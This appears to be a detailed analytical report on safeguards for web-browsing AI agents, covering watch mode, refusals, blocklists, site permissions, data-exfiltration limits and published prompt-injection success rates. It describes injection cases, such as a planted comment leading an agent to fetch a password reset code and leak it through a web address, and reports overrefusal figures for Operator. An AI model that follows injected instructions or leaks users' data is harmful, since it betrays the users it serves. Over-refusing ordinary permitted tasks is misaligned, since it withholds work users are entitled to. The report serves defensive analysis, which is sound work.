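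Developers have applied all three safeguards to online banking. OpenAI required users to watch ChatGPT agent while it was logged in to a bank account and trained it to refuse money transfers. Anthropic blocked financial sites when it first tested Claude for Chrome.

### How watch mode works

OpenAI introduced watch mode with Operator, for websites where a mistake could do more harm than usual. OpenAI gives the example of email, where Operator might inadvertently share sensitive information. The safeguard works in four steps:

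1. Operator opens a site that OpenAI counts as sensitive.
2. It works as usual while the user stays on the page and remains active.
3. If the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, Operator pauses automatically and displays a warning.
4. Once the user comes back, they can resume the task.

Watch mode depends only on the site and on what the user is doing, so it works even if the agent doesn't detect a problem. A confirmation, by contrast, fails if the agent doesn't recognise that its next click will send an email. But watch mode requires the user to stay at the computer, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the task.

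OpenAI changed the details in later products:

| Product | What triggers watch mode | What pauses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Certain sites, such as email | The user becomes inactive or leaves the page |
| ChatGPT agent | A sensitive context in the visual browser, such as a logged-in email or bank account; it then stays on for the rest of the task | The user becomes inactive or leaves the ChatGPT conversation |
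| Atlas | Specific sensitive sites, such as financial institutions | The user moves away from the tab |

Operator's watch mode depended on the site, so it presumably ended when the agent moved on to an ordinary page. In ChatGPT agent, OpenAI kept it on until the task was over. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a hotel booking in their email and then compare restaurants nearby. The restaurant pages aren't sensitive, but the agent still has the email in its context, and an attacker could try to extract it through an injection on one of those pages. Under ChatGPT agent's rule, the user has to watch the restaurant search too.

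However, OpenAI described the rule only for the visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also read private files and messages through connectors, so the same information could apparently enter its context with nobody watching.

OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that the agent in its Atlas web browser would pause on certain sites to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI later explained that Atlas alerts the user that the site is sensitive and requires them to keep the tab active. That explanation doesn't mention user inactivity, so a user could perhaps leave the tab open and walk away.

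### Whether anyone is watching

Watch mode can check that a user is present, but not that they are paying attention. Someone can keep the right tab open while reading their phone. OpenAI compares watching an agent on a bank's website to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car, which a driver can also do without paying attention.

People who supervise a mostly reliable system tend to relax. SiliconANGLE (2025) warned in a discussion of Claude's approval prompts that all computer users eventually suffer from "automation bias", a tendency to stop checking what an automated system does. The testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment became less careful as their sessions went on.

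Watching an agent is probably harder than answering its requests. The Claude Code testers had to make a decision before each command ran, whereas a person in watch mode has to spot the error and step in without being asked. They may also have very little time. For example, they have to catch an email to the wrong person while the agent is still writing it. A hidden injection doesn't appear on the screen, so the user can see only its effects, such as the agent opening a message unrelated to the task.

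Watch mode still makes it more likely that someone is there to read a confirmation request or a detector's warning when it appears. It also prevents an agent from working in an email account for hours while its user is away.

Watch mode helps only on sites that OpenAI counts as sensitive, and Instacart apparently wasn't one when Operator bought eggs there. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) described trying Atlas on an online banking site and on GitHub, where programmers store code, within days of its October 2025 launch. Neither site seemed to trigger watch mode, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application.

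One informal attempt can't show how often watch mode failed. Willison had also switched applications rather than tabs, so Atlas may have treated the tab as still active. That would still be a weakness, because someone typing in another program isn't watching the agent. The bank is the more worrying case, since OpenAI's example of a sensitive site was a financial institution.

OpenAI published recall figures for Operator's confirmations, refusals and injection detector, but none for watch mode. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of sensitive sites triggered it, or how often a watching user stopped a mistake.

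### What replaced watch mode in 2026

OpenAI has withdrawn the products that used watch mode. It merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it now lists as "no longer available". OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

One replacement is a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says users can start a task and close their own computer while ChatGPT keeps working. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. It can work unattended on sites that hold private data, since OpenAI's suggested uses include reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software.

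The help page doesn't mention watch mode, and neither do *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* and *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's pages on two other ways for its agents to use the web. OpenAI therefore appears to have replaced watch mode with site permissions and confirmations, though it may still apply similar, undocumented checks. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had said it might revisit the rule as other safeguards improved.

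A requirement to watch would also make little sense for OpenAI's newest agents, because nobody could supervise them all day. OpenAI introduced these "always-on agents", called dots, in September 2026 (*Introducing dots*) and extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide in December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought has become cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves.

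For some purchases, OpenAI now checks that the user is present at payment. It introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

This is a better use of the user's time than watch mode, because they need to be present for only a few seconds and have the important details in front of them. A fingerprint still doesn't prove that they read the total. The check also covers only Wallet purchases, initially for adult Pro subscribers in the United States, so it wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the wrong person.

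Whether users are less safe without watch mode depends on how many mistakes and attacks they used to catch by watching. Well-placed confirmations may protect them better if they caught few.

### Refusing lawful tasks

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some lawful tasks that the company considered too risky for an early agent, such as banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. It calls this practice proactive refusal. A user who requests a bank transfer has usually done nothing wrong, and the refusal protects them from the agent's errors. Operator also refuses to order regulated chemicals, but there the purpose is to prevent misuse by the user.

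Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a synthetic test set, though OpenAI did not publish the set's size. OpenAI describes some tasks, such as buying and selling stocks, as fully restricted, but a rule that relies on the model's training will sometimes fail. Operator may miss a larger share of risky tasks in everyday use, because synthetic requests probably state the risky goal plainly, while a real user might mention a bank transfer halfway through a list of household chores.

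OpenAI later published results on a narrower group of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. The original Operator refused 92% of them, the o3 version 98% and ChatGPT agent 89%. ChatGPT agent therefore failed to refuse 11%, more than five times the rate of the o3 version it replaced.

OpenAI doesn't explain the decline. ChatGPT agent used a different model, and OpenAI may have balanced caution and usefulness differently. The agent did better on gambling and other prohibited financial activities, refusing 97% of tasks, and on tasks that invade someone's privacy, refusing 98.5%. In all ten manual tests, it also refused to make decisions about matters such as housing, employment or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. With only ten tests, though, its true refusal rate could be as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level.

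If ChatGPT agent failed to refuse a money transfer, two other safeguards could still have prevented a loss. Logging in to the bank should have triggered watch mode, and the agent should then have asked for confirmation before the transfer. An honest user could then have noticed a wrong amount or recipient.

OpenAI also counts these refusals among its defences against prompt injection. This is reasonable, because an agent that won't transfer money for its user is presumably less likely to do so for a stranger. But OpenAI's refusal results don't show how well refusals protect against injection, because OpenAI says the tests measure responses to tasks, not to instructions planted on a web page.

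Some of Operator's refusals came from its system prompt. The version in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025) tells the model to refuse tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes, controlled substances, weapons, gambling and song lyrics. Willison guessed that lyrics were on the list because music companies are quick to sue, in which case that refusal protects OpenAI more than the user.

In every approval mode, Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from creating accounts, executing trades, giving investment advice and modifying system files, in addition to the bans on purchases and permanent deletions. Anthropic's list also prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content". Claude can't apply that rule too literally if the user wants help answering email. The list doesn't include refusal rates, so it doesn't show how reliably Claude complies.

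### The cost in needless refusals

An agent that refused everything would score 100% on all of these tests. OpenAI therefore also measured overrefusal, the refusal of requests that the agent should have accepted. It did so in two ways, and the scores run in opposite directions:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Operator | Operator, o3 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not_overrefuse" (higher is better) | 90% | 55% | Not published |
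| "Overrefusals" (lower is better) | Not published | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The 55% means Operator refused about 45% of the acceptable requests in the test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI acknowledged the difference and said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious.

OpenAI had developed the test for ChatGPT conversations, not browser tasks, so the result doesn't mean that Operator turned down almost half of its users' requests. Such tests usually favour harmless requests that sound dangerous, because cautious models get those wrong. Operator presumably refused ordinary tasks, such as ordering groceries, far less often.

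The extra caution brought some benefit. On a harder set of harmful requests, Operator avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o in one category, sexual exploitation.

OpenAI reported the second measure, along with tests of harmful tasks for agents, when it released the o3 version. Needless refusals fell from 0.30 to 0.13. The two measures can't be combined to claim a fall from 45% to 13%, because the original Operator scored differently on each.

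Over the same period, the refusal rates for illicit activities and prohibited financial activities both rose from 97% to 100%. At least in these tests, the o3 version was evidently better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If OpenAI had only made the agent less cautious, it should have refused fewer harmful tasks.

OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT agent needlessly refused online tasks. Refusals of high-stakes financial tasks fell from 98% to 89%, but without that figure it is hard to tell whether the agent became more useful in exchange or only got worse at following the rule. It still refused some questions needlessly, as OpenAI blamed mistaken refusals for most of its wrong answers to one group of questions in a social bias test.

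### Blocked sites

To refuse a risky task, the model must recognise that it is risky. The software around the model can block a site whatever the model decides, so blocking is more dependable for the sites on the list, but it also prevents harmless uses of them.

OpenAI blocked Operator from websites that could enable activities prohibited by its usage policies, and applied a similar rule to ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT agent blocklist covered connectors as well as the browser, so the agent couldn't avoid the block by switching tools. If the agent tried to open a restricted site, the task did not proceed for that site.

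These blocks mainly prevent misuse by the user, who can approve a confirmation but can't waive a block. OpenAI listed watch mode among its measures against harmful requests to ChatGPT agent. Watch mode can't dissuade a malicious user, but it might make it harder for one person to run many harmful tasks at once.

A blocklist based on prohibited uses gives much less protection against hostile content, because attackers can put injections on ordinary sites. An injection in an email reaches the agent through the user's own mail service, and blocking that service would make the agent much less useful.

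Anthropic blocked financial sites in the 2025 pilot of its Chrome extension because, although banking is legitimate, an attacker who misdirects the agent can do great damage in a bank account.

Anthropic has since relaxed this block. Adult and piracy sites remain blocked, but Claude can now open financial sites if the user gives permission. Anthropic still prohibits financial transactions and strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts. A user could therefore let Claude look up a bank balance, but Claude should refuse to transfer money. The protection now depends more on the user's judgement and on Claude following the rules than it did when financial sites were blocked.

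Anthropic says its blocklist probably misses some sites in the blocked categories, and it asks users to report them.

Website owners can block agents too. OpenAI warns that some sites restrict automated browsers and that its cloud browser may fail on a site that works normally for a person. Operator's prompt required the user to take over for tests that check whether a visitor is human, and Anthropic prohibits Claude from bypassing them. These rules help websites control whom they admit and make it harder to use an agent for bulk sign-ups or spam.

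### Permission for individual sites

Developers can't know which sites each user trusts, so both companies also let users decide. When Claude in Chrome needs permission for a site, the user can allow a single action, always allow actions on that site, or decline. Even on sites the user has chosen to always allow, Claude asks before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information.

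With manual approval in the older side panel, Claude can also ask for access to several sites at once by listing those it expects to use in its plan. It has to request any others separately. If a user approves a plan to compare flights on two travel sites, an injection that sends Claude to a third site should lead to a new request.

OpenAI's Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent, similarly asks for permission before it uses each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it or decline. OpenAI labels the setting that turns off these requests "Elevated Risk". OpenAI's cloud browser has a middle option, in which ChatGPT reviews the web address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe.

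Site permissions limit where the agent can go, but they don't make the content of an approved site safe. If a user approves their email service, the agent can read every message there, including an attacker's. Attackers can also post customer reviews on shopping sites and comments on public pages. Anthropic advises users to avoid sites with content from unknown sources, but this is hard to follow for email because most people receive messages from strangers.

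Permissions also do little to prevent misuse, because a user with harmful intentions can approve any site that the developer hasn't blocked. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, however, administrators can set a blocklist that overrides the user's permissions, or an allowlist that restricts Claude to approved sites.

An allowlist is the stronger of these because it also excludes malicious sites that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic recommends a restrictive one for organisations with sensitive data. It also switches the extension off by default for organisations that have enabled settings for HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. If an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the default policy. This suits an office that uses the same few tools every day, but it would be too restrictive for someone planning a holiday.

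### Steering Claude away from sites before the 2024 election

Developers can also discourage an agent from using a site without blocking it. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used systems for "nudging" Claude away from social media posts, domain registration and government websites. It was worried about misuse that people might see as undermining trust in the vote.

These measures were directed at misuse by users rather than attacks by websites. A government website is unlikely to attack an agent, but someone might use an agent to interfere with a public service. A person could also use an agent to flood social media with posts or register domain names for fake news sites.

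Anthropic did not explain how the nudging worked or how often it succeeded. A nudge still allows legitimate requests, and most people have ordinary reasons for registering a domain or visiting a government website. But it also makes it easier for a determined user to persist than a block would.

Anthropic promised to keep evaluating the measures during the beta. Its current lists of blocked sites and prohibited actions for Claude in Chrome don't mention social media posts or domain registration, and they don't ban government websites. OpenAI now suggests using its cloud browser to find an appointment at the DMV, the US office that issues driving licences.

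## Limits on sending private data out

An agent with access to a user's email can read both private messages and text from strangers, and site permissions cannot separate the two. Developers therefore also limit what data it can reach and where the agent can send it. These limits can prevent a leak even after the model has followed an injected instruction.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

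- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker controls
- a way to send information to the outside world

OpenAI gives an example for ChatGPT agent that involves all three. A user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While looking at restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment that leads it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. The attack would fail if the agent could not access Gmail, did not read the comment, or could not contact the website.

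Removing any one condition stops the leak, but lecture slides from UT Austin point out that the task often makes one of them unavoidable. An agent that helps with email needs two of them, since the inbox holds both private data and messages from strangers, so the remaining option is to block the ways data can get out. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that researchers had reported in their products, including one in Operator, usually by closing the route the data took out.

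Willison also describes a "Rule of Two" shared by a security researcher at Meta. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three risky properties within a session until developers can reliably detect injections. A limit per session is practical because a person can research hotels in one session and answer email in another. It works less well if the agent remembers the first session during the second.

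The table shows which condition each safeguard limits. Training and detectors leave all three conditions in place and only make an injection less likely to succeed.

| Safeguard | Condition it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the agent's memory of past chats | Private data | Accounts and files the user connects |
| Working without the user's logins | Private data | Details in the user's request |
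| A separate virtual machine | Private data | Anything the developer puts on that machine |
| Blocked or approved sites | Hostile content and the way out | Strangers' text on permitted sites |
| Restrictions on the terminal's network requests | The way out | The visual browser |
| Checking web addresses before the agent opens them | The way out | Emails and web forms |
| Confirmations and watch mode | The way out | Leaks that neither the agent nor the user notices |
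| Training and injection detectors | None | Attacks that fool the model and the detector |

### Two tests of data exfiltration

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent against two kinds of exfiltration attack in its visual browser. In one test, the private data was already in the conversation, and the attacker only had to make the agent send it. In the dinner example, this data could be the calendar entries the agent read to pick a date. In the other test, the agent had to fetch the data first, as it did with the reset code.

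OpenAI reported how often each model resisted:

| Model | Data already in the conversation | Agent must fetch the data |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, original version | 75% | 58% |
| Operator, o3 version | 80% | 75% |
| ChatGPT agent | 78% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent therefore failed in 22% of cases when it already had the data and in 33% when it had to fetch it. All three models did worse on the second test, which is surprising because an attack with more steps gives the model more chances to detect it. One possible reason is that agents look things up so often that another request to do so seems ordinary. The testers may also have written more convincing attacks for that test.

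ChatGPT agent did better than the original Operator on both tests but worse than the o3 version it replaced. The 2-point difference on the first test could easily be chance. The 8-point difference on the second is more worrying, because ChatGPT agent failed about a third more often. But OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, and with 100 cases per model even an 8-point difference could be chance. If the decline is real, OpenAI's progress on irrelevant instructions, where ChatGPT agent beat both versions of Operator, did not carry over to attacks that steal data.

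These scores measure only the model's behaviour, without the monitors, confirmations and network restrictions around it. The 67% means that about one in three such attacks fooled the model, but fewer may have stolen a user's data. If the other safeguards had stopped nine out of ten of the attacks that fooled it, about 3% of all attacks would have succeeded. OpenAI didn't publish a success rate for attacks on the complete product. Outsiders can't assume that the safeguards fail independently, because an injection that makes the agent treat sending a file as routine may also keep it from asking for confirmation.

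The two tests call for different safeguards. Limiting the accounts and files an agent can reach helps against the second kind of attack, because the agent has less to fetch. It helps less against the first kind, because the agent often has the data for a good reason, as when it needs a calendar to organise a dinner. In such cases, protection has to come from the model's resistance to the attack or from limits on what the agent can send out.

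### Memory and terminal limits at launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with two limits that did not depend on the model's judgement. It switched off ChatGPT's memory and restricted the terminal's network access.

Memory lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations and, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, now also from saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. If an agent carried all this into every task, an injection on a recipe page might expose a medical question the user had asked months before. OpenAI disabled memory at launch to prevent injections from extracting such data. The inconvenience was small, since users only had to repeat their preferences, but disabling memory did not protect data in the accounts they had connected.

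In the terminal, OpenAI allowed only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page or file, and only for downloading images, certain datasets (such as commonly used government ones) and associated information. Programs normally use other kinds of request to submit forms or upload files, so this rule should have prevented the agent from directly uploading a private file through the terminal.

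A GET request can still carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and often logs it. If an injection makes the agent request an address containing the user's private information, whoever runs the site can read that information in the log, regardless of what the site sends back. The request may happen in the background, when the agent loads an image or previews a link, so the user may never notice.

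The restriction on what the terminal could download was therefore probably more important than the restriction to GET. An attacker can't normally read the logs of a government data site. But anyone can host an image, and OpenAI did not say which sites images could come from. OpenAI also used monitors and filters on the terminal. The visual browser had no equivalent restriction because it needs to submit forms.

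### Checking links against a public index

Security researchers had known about leaks through web addresses for years. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes one that worked without a click from the user. Its author reported the leak to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest there in fixing it. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same problem, and in May 2023 Microsoft generally stopped it from loading images.

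In January 2026, OpenAI described a check that covers ChatGPT and its agents when they retrieve web content:

1. A crawler builds an index of public web addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the system either directs the agent to a different website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

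Checking addresses against an index of the public web works even if the injection has completely fooled the model. An address that already existed on the public web is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and one that an attacker has just made the agent assemble from those secrets will almost certainly be missing from the index.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an agent could start on a trusted site and end up on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and OpenAI worried that people would learn to click through them.

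The public index has a similar problem, though probably a smaller one. Many legitimate addresses aren't public, such as a private link to a shared document. OpenAI said in November 2025 that users would have to approve certain links, especially on websites that ask the company not to catalogue them. But users may not be able to tell whether a long address contains anything private. Even when every address is public, an agent's choice of which one to open could still reveal something, although far less than an address that contains the data itself.

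The check covers only data that leaves through a web address. It doesn't establish that a page is trustworthy or free of injections, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. It also wouldn't stop an agent from attaching bank statements to an email, because the agent can send the email without opening a link. To prevent that, users still depend on the model, the detectors and confirmations.

Google sets fixed rules on outgoing links and tests whether they work. Before launch, its red teams hid injections in shared documents, emails and web pages to see whether Gemini would leak private data through the browser. The tests were meant to find gaps and strengthen the defences, but Google did not publish how often data leaked.

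### Accidental disclosure

Injection detectors can't catch an agent that shares private data by mistake, because there is no attack to detect, and link checks don't cover data submitted through forms. OpenAI relied mainly on user confirmations, which it said mitigated most of this risk for Operator.

The tests of accidental disclosure were very small. OpenAI manually reviewed nine scenarios for the o3 version of Operator and found "a low level of residual risk". It also tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight.

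Eight passes without a failure rule out only a high leak rate. An agent that leaked data in 10% of these tasks would have a 43% chance of passing all eight. At the 95% confidence level, the true pass rate could be as low as about 69%. To show that fewer than 1% of tasks led to a leak, OpenAI would have needed about 300 passes without a failure.

The nine Operator scenarios are even harder to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many went wrong or how much risk it considered low.

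The small samples are still somewhat useful. OpenAI picked risky tasks for ChatGPT agent, so everyday tasks should cause fewer leaks, and a person reviewing each case can judge whether sharing a detail was appropriate. But the developer's own staff can test only for mistakes they think of. The agent also seems to have passed as long as it did not share data without confirmation, so if it had asked permission to send too much, the user would have had to notice.

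### Isolation and logged-out browsing

Developers and users can also keep private data away from the agent, so that a successful injection gives the attacker little to steal. Much of Anthropic's 2024 advice to developers, quoted by Willison (2024), took this approach, including the recommendation to use a dedicated virtual machine.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs separately from the developer's own. An agent inside it can't open the developer's documents or use the accounts in their browser unless the developer puts them there. This protects everything the task doesn't need, but an injection can still reach whatever the developer provides for the task, such as an email account logged in on the virtual machine.

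Anthropic also advised restricting the domains that the agent can visit. The agent then sees fewer pages that might contain an injection and has fewer places to send data. The protection is weaker if a permitted site lets strangers both post and read, as a public forum does, because an attacker could plant the injection and collect the data there.

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a simpler option for ordinary users, a logged-out mode in which the agent started tasks without the user's logins. OpenAI recommended this mode for jobs such as holiday research. A malicious hotel review might still make the agent recommend the wrong hotel, but the agent couldn't then read the user's inbox.

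Logged-out mode helps only if the user remembers to choose it and the task doesn't need an account. Even then, the agent may still have had access to some personal information. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that Atlas carried ChatGPT's memory across sites, and it's unclear whether the agent could use that memory while logged out.

When a task required an account, users of ChatGPT agent could take over the browser and type the password themselves. OpenAI captured no screenshots during the takeover, so the model did not receive the password. But the site's cookies stayed in the browser, so the agent could use the account in later tasks without the password. OpenAI therefore advised users to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions and to enable only the apps that a task required.

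### What became of the launch limits

OpenAI said in July 2025 that it might revisit both the memory and the terminal limits, but it doesn't mention lifting either one in its release notes for ChatGPT agent. Instead, it withdrew the product and replaced it with ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks announced on 9 July 2026. Neither limit seems to have carried over to ChatGPT Work.

Memory is available again. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, examined the product from the outside and found that ChatGPT gives the agent a profile of the user and a summary of recent tasks when a task begins. The agent can also search the user's earlier chats. It can't edit the profile, but an injection could still leak it by making the agent read and send its contents.

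The network restrictions are much looser too. In January 2026, Willison found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (2026) that the environment in which ordinary ChatGPT ran code still blocked general internet access, though it had a separate way to download files from selected public addresses. In August, he tested the newer product for *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its code environment could install software and communicate with outside services, apparently on any domain, according to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic's equivalent for Claude allowed only a short list of domains.

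The agent can also reach more accounts without the user present. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that since 25 August 2026, users have been able to sign in to websites through Work's cloud browser and stay signed in. OpenAI says the username and password go directly to the remote browser, where the model can't see them, and a separate model first checks the sign-in request for phishing. The agent can still use the open session until it expires or the user clears it.

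ChatGPT Work therefore meets all three conditions for a leak. Willison complained that OpenAI had not explained how it defends the product against injections. However, the cloud browser asks for permission by default before it visits a new site, and Shlok found that the system also records whether the agent is allowed to move files to or from each site. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* adds that organisations have separate controls for browser use and network access.

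Users' data may be no less safe after the change, because OpenAI's newer models may resist injections better and the company may use undisclosed checks. But unlike better resistance, the old limits protected memory even if an injection succeeded, because the agent had no access to it.

OpenAI still offers limits of this kind as an option called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests to websites that an attacker might control. OpenAI also disables file downloads and agent mode itself.

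OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting targets the last stage of an attack, when private data is sent out. It doesn't remove injections from what ChatGPT reads, and it leaves memory unchanged. Connected apps still pose some risk, particularly in organisations that choose which apps to allow. OpenAI advises administrators in these organisations not to let ChatGPT make changes in an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. For example, an agent that can't open a hostile website might still be able to copy a confidential figure into a document that outsiders can read.

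## What the published success rates show

All of these safeguards fail some of the time, so developers rely on each one to catch what the others miss. OpenAI described Operator's safeguards as layers that each reduce the risk further. Its figures for each layer can be combined into a single estimate only by assuming that the layers fail independently, which probably isn't true.

### Multiplying the layers

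To make Operator do something harmful, an injection generally had to fool the model, get past the injection detector and lead to an action that the agent took without asking. OpenAI's tests gave a failure rate for each layer:

- The model was susceptible to 23% of the injections in the 31-scenario test.
- The detector missed 1% of the attacks from red-teaming sessions.
- The agent failed to ask for confirmation before 8% of the actions that required it.

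If the layers failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 0.23 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.000184, or about 1 in 5,400.

OpenAI doesn't claim this rate, and its data don't support it. One attack can defeat several layers, because a message that looks genuine to the model may also look genuine to the detector and the user. For example, when Operator mistook a survey email for the user's own request, its confirmation question repeated the mistake.

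The estimate also relies on attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Before OpenAI updated the detector for newly discovered attacks, its recall was 79%. At that recall, the combined rate rises to about 1 in 260.

Confirmations cover only the actions on OpenAI's list, so they don't stop an injection that makes the agent recommend the wrong apartment. Even for listed actions, they stop an attack only if the user rejects the action. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Operator's users rejected dangerous actions at the same rate and the detector had 79% recall, about 1 attack in 24 would succeed, even if the layers failed independently.

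There is a little evidence that Operator's layers complemented each other. The detector missed one of the 77 attempts in its test, and that attack did not fool Operator, so none got past both. But with 77 attempts, the true rate of getting past both could still be as high as about 4%, compared with the 0.23% obtained by multiplying the two published rates.

Anthropic says its newer safeguards, probes that check what Claude reads and a classifier that checks what Claude does, "fail independently" because they act at different points. Checking different things should help, but it doesn't make the failures statistically independent. The "mailbox hygiene" email, for example, might get past both. For others to test the claim, Anthropic would need to publish how often each safeguard fails alone and how often both fail on the same attack.

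### What happens when attackers try again

If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is about 63%. A safeguard that keeps the success rate low can therefore still give little protection against someone who can keep trying.

Tests with repeated attacks show that real attempts are not independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's desktop test, which gave Gray Swan's automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios.

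| Model and test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, desktop | 7.14% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker in every case, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Against Opus 5, the attacker succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the fourteen scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5% per attempt.

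This is good news for a user whose tasks resemble the other thirteen scenarios. But an attacker who knew about the weak scenario could target it, with roughly an even chance of success within ten attempts.

Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios used for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. However, an attacker can get many attempts by emailing many people once each.

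### Attempts, scenarios and attacks seen

Published rates can differ simply because developers count different things. A rate per scenario, unlike a rate per attempt, rises as the attacker gets more tries, because one success in a scenario is enough. For Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, Anthropic and its later system card for Opus 5 give both:

| Test of Opus 4.8 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
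|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, no safeguards | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Browser, safeguards in the Opus 4.8 card | 10 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| Browser, probes and action classifier | 10 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Desktop, no safeguards | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |

Without safeguards, the desktop attacker succeeded in half of the scenarios, with twenty times as many tries per scenario as the browser attacker. The lower success rate per attempt on the desktop therefore doesn't show that the unprotected model is safer there. With safeguards, the number of desktop scenarios in which the attacker succeeded rose from seven to eight, but this isn't meaningful because the increase comes from a single successful attempt out of 200.

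More importantly, safeguards that worked very well in the browser made little difference on the desktop. Anthropic reports desktop results with probes but not with the action classifier, so the full set of safeguards might do better. Opus 5 was also much harder to attack on the desktop, with or without probes. Still, a rate measured in a browser isn't a reliable guide for someone who lets an agent control a whole desktop.

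Anthropic's success rates for browser attacks count only the attacks that the model saw. Anthropic found that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the newer models in the comparison, but a larger share of the attacks that reached it succeeded. Counting every attack would have made Opus 4.5 look more resistant than it was.

Success rates that count only attacks the agent encountered are best for comparing how well models resist them. They don't measure how often a user will be harmed, which also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack.

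### Why Opus 4.8 has three different rates

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports a browser attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome reports a rate below 0.08%. These figures differ mainly because they describe different sets of safeguards.

For the system card, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers to find attacks for 129 web environments it had kept out of training. A program in each environment checked whether an attack had succeeded. The 31.5% rate is for the model alone, and the 0.5% rate is for the model with the safeguards Anthropic used at the time. Those safeguards were probably mainly the probes, which Anthropic credits for most of the added protection.

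Anthropic later ran Opus 4.8 on the same number of environments with both the probes and the action classifier. One of about 1,290 attacks succeeded, a rate of 0.078%. This matches the "less than 0.08%" on the Anthropic help page.

The page's description of the test doesn't quite match, though, because it says the testing "combines known effective attack techniques", which is how Anthropic described its older, automated browser test. On that test, Anthropic reported 0.08% for a different model, Opus 4.6. The later result for Opus 4.8 is the more likely source, since the model and safeguards match, but Anthropic should say which test it means.

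On the same environments, the fall from 0.5% to 0.08% means only about five or six fewer successful attacks. With extended thinking off, successful attacks rose from zero to one. There is strong evidence that safeguards greatly reduced the original 31.5% success rate, but only weak evidence for small differences between the protected versions.

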